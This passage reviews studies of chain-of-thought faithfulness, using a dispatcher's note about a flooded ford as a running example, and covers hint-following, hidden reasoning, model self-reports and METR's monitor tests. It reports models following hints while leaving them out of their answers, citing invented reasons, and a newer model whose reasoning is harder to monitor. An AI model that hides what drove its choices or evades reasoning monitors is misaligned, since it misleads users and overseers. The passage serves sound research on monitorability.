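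In the ford example, the model might write, "The dispatcher prefers the long road, but safety should decide this. The ford has probably flooded, so take the long road." A phrase search would count this as acknowledging the note, but a judge checking whether the model says it relied on the note would not, because the model attributes its choice entirely to the flood. If the note did change the model's choice, the driver learns that the note exists but gets a false account of its effect.

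The better measure depends on what the reader needs. Someone checking for outside influences may only need the reasoning to mention the note, because they can then remove the note and ask the model again. But someone who wants to know why the model chose the road needs an accurate description of the note's effect.

The method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve with the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. These changes are hard to reconcile with the statement in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable across the two methods. Young did not check either method against human-labelled cases, so nobody knows which is more accurate.

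### Reasoning that the user never sees

A user who reads only a reasoning model's final answer may miss a hint that appears in the hidden reasoning. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. The table shows the results for 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. They come from the same experiment, this time including the rearranged options.

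| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Among cases in which the model followed the hint, this happened 19.6% of the time for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% of the time for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning mentioned the hint 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did.

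Young's *Lie to Me* describes this gap as models systematically suppressing acknowledgment of the hint in their answers. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask them to justify it, so an answer can leave out the hint just because it is short.

The word search is also crude. It misses paraphrases, which would make the rates of mention too low, but it counts common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could make them too high. The 11.8% with no mention in either place is therefore only an estimate of how often the text never referred to the hint.

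If the dispatcher appears in the model's hidden reasoning but the answer gives only the reason that the ford may have flooded, the developer can find the missing cause but the driver can't. A summary of the reasoning could also leave out the note.

### Asking the model to report hints

The driver could ask the model whether anything else in the message influenced it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this and related approaches with eleven models in December 2025. The study included 9,154 trials, and all its hints pointed to wrong answers.

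When the prompt asked only for step-by-step thinking, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials (20.7%). The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2, 7% for Claude Opus 4, 32.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates look much worse than Young's, but most of the difference could be because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly.

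When told that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, the models mentioned the hint in 21.8% of trials, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

After each answer, Mehta asked whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of the trials with the ordinary prompt, the models said they had noticed a hint. Mehta concludes that they saw the information and chose not to report it. But as with other after-the-fact explanations, the models could have based their answer on rereading the conversation, and a model can notice a hint without being influenced by it.

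Mehta also told the models to check for hints before answering and to state whether they would follow them. The models then mentioned a hint in all 1,969 trials, but they also appeared to report one in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. Both figures may be too high, because the program that counted mentions looked for words such as "hint" and "notice". It would count "I notice no hints" as a report of a hint.

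In a further comparison, the instruction also lowered the models' accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them follow the misleading hints 23.7 points more often. A driver who asks the model to look for notes and suggestions might therefore learn about the dispatcher's preference but make the model more likely to act on it.

### Incomplete reasoning that still matters

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithful. A model's answer comes from a very large number of computations, and a few paragraphs of text have to leave most of them out. They argue that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete but otherwise accurate about how the model reached its answer.

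Part of this dispute is about definitions, because Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness. But Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models that leave out a hint in one run mention it in others. They used three small models, and in the first run, at least 80% of switches came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then generated 128 responses to each question and calculated how likely a smaller sample would be to contain at least one mention:

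faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switch to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and k is the sample size. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. If the dispatcher's note changes the route in 20 runs and the reasoning mentions the note in four of them, a random sample of five of the 20 will include at least one mention with probability 1 − C(16, 5) / C(20, 5), or about 0.72.

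When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 for samples of 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in metadata or consisted of black squares beside the answers, larger samples hardly helped any of the models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness about the professor is incompleteness.

The result does show that Gemma could mention the professor, but the chance of seeing at least one mention rises with the number of runs. If each run had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 runs would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. The driver normally reads one run, so repeated sampling is more useful to an experimenter looking for possible causes than for defending any particular piece of reasoning.

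They also argue that a hint can influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. The dispatcher's note might make the model start by writing about danger instead of travel time, and that text might lead it to choose the long road. The experimenter can test this by pairing the same reasoning with a message that has no note.

Suppose, as before, that the model chooses the long road 60% of the time without the note and 95% with it, and that it does so 85% of the time when it gets only the reasoning that the note produced. The reasoning then accounts for 25 of the 35 percentage points that the note adds. The paragraphs about flooding helped to produce the choice rather than merely justifying one the model had already made, but the driver still doesn't learn about the note from them. Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind in their experiments, where part of a hint's influence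 came through reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

### Why the difficulty of the hint matters

METR's main objection to the hint experiments is that the hints are too easy. A model that reads "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" can settle on A without writing anything down, so its written reasoning can omit the professor. If a hint takes several steps to work out, the model may need to write them down to use it. METR therefore expects complex behaviour, such as planning sabotage, to be easier to detect in the written reasoning than simple behaviour.

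To test this, METR assembled 199 hard maths problems with whole-number answers, which are difficult to guess. For each model, it kept only the problems the model got wrong in all ten attempts without help. If the model then solved one of these with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, from ones that stated the answer to ones that required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. To measure a clue's difficulty, METR gave each model the clue by itself, asked it to solve the clue without written reasoning, and repeated this with 100 variations. It classed a clue as trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and as requiring reasoning if it was right at most 1% of the time. The three kinds of clue that METR had copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for all three models it studied,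 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B.

METR then applied two standards to the reasoning. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. For example, if the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a model could write that it had dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, and then it could add 7. This would fail the strict standard, because the model cites an invented dream instead of the clue, but pass the relaxed one.

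Under the strict standard, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, and the models may not have used the clue in those three.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. Even for clues that the models could use without reasoning, it detected 99% on average. So reasoning that leaves out a cause can still contain enough evidence for a reader to suspect one.

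The results are impressive, but the evidence is less varied than the number of runs suggests. On average, only about 55 clues per model and prompt required reasoning, and many were variations on the same template. METR also had to tell the models firmly to use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore, and this instruction may have made the models write about the clues more often. Finally, the model couldn't solve the problems in the runs with clues but could solve those in the runs without them, which may have helped o3 tell the runs apart.

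That last difference matters especially for the ford. A model that can't solve a maths problem has no legitimate way to reach the answer, so its reasoning is likely to look odd when the answer appears. But the driver's model has an excellent reason to choose the long road, so its reasoning about the flood would look normal whether or not the dispatcher's note had decided the choice.

METR's results also describe models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's because Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI bases this finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

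### Whether the ford is an easy case

Avoiding the flooded ford counts as easy by METR's measure if the model does it reliably in runs without written reasoning. Using the dispatcher's note is easier still, because the note names the road. METR lists sycophantic answers among the simple behaviours that may not appear in the reasoning.

A harder route problem would give more reason to trust the model's written reasoning. The message might describe thirty roads with different closing times, or the dispatcher might ask for "the road the ambulance took during the last flood", which the model would have to find in a long log. As with Li and colleagues' mazes, the model would probably need to write out some of the steps to find the route, and a reader could check them.

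Whether a model can use a cause without stating it depends on how hard that cause is to use, not on how hard the whole problem is. For example, after working through the closures on thirty roads, the model might find two routes equally good and pick the one the dispatcher prefers without mentioning that preference.

To test whether the model can use the dispatcher's note without writing about it, the experimenter can add the note to the prompt that asks for only the name of a road. If the note changes the model's choice there, its absence from the stated reasoning is poor evidence that it had no effect. If the note changes the choice only when the model reasons first, its absence is better evidence that it had no effect, though the note could still have affected the choice by changing what the model wrote about the flood.
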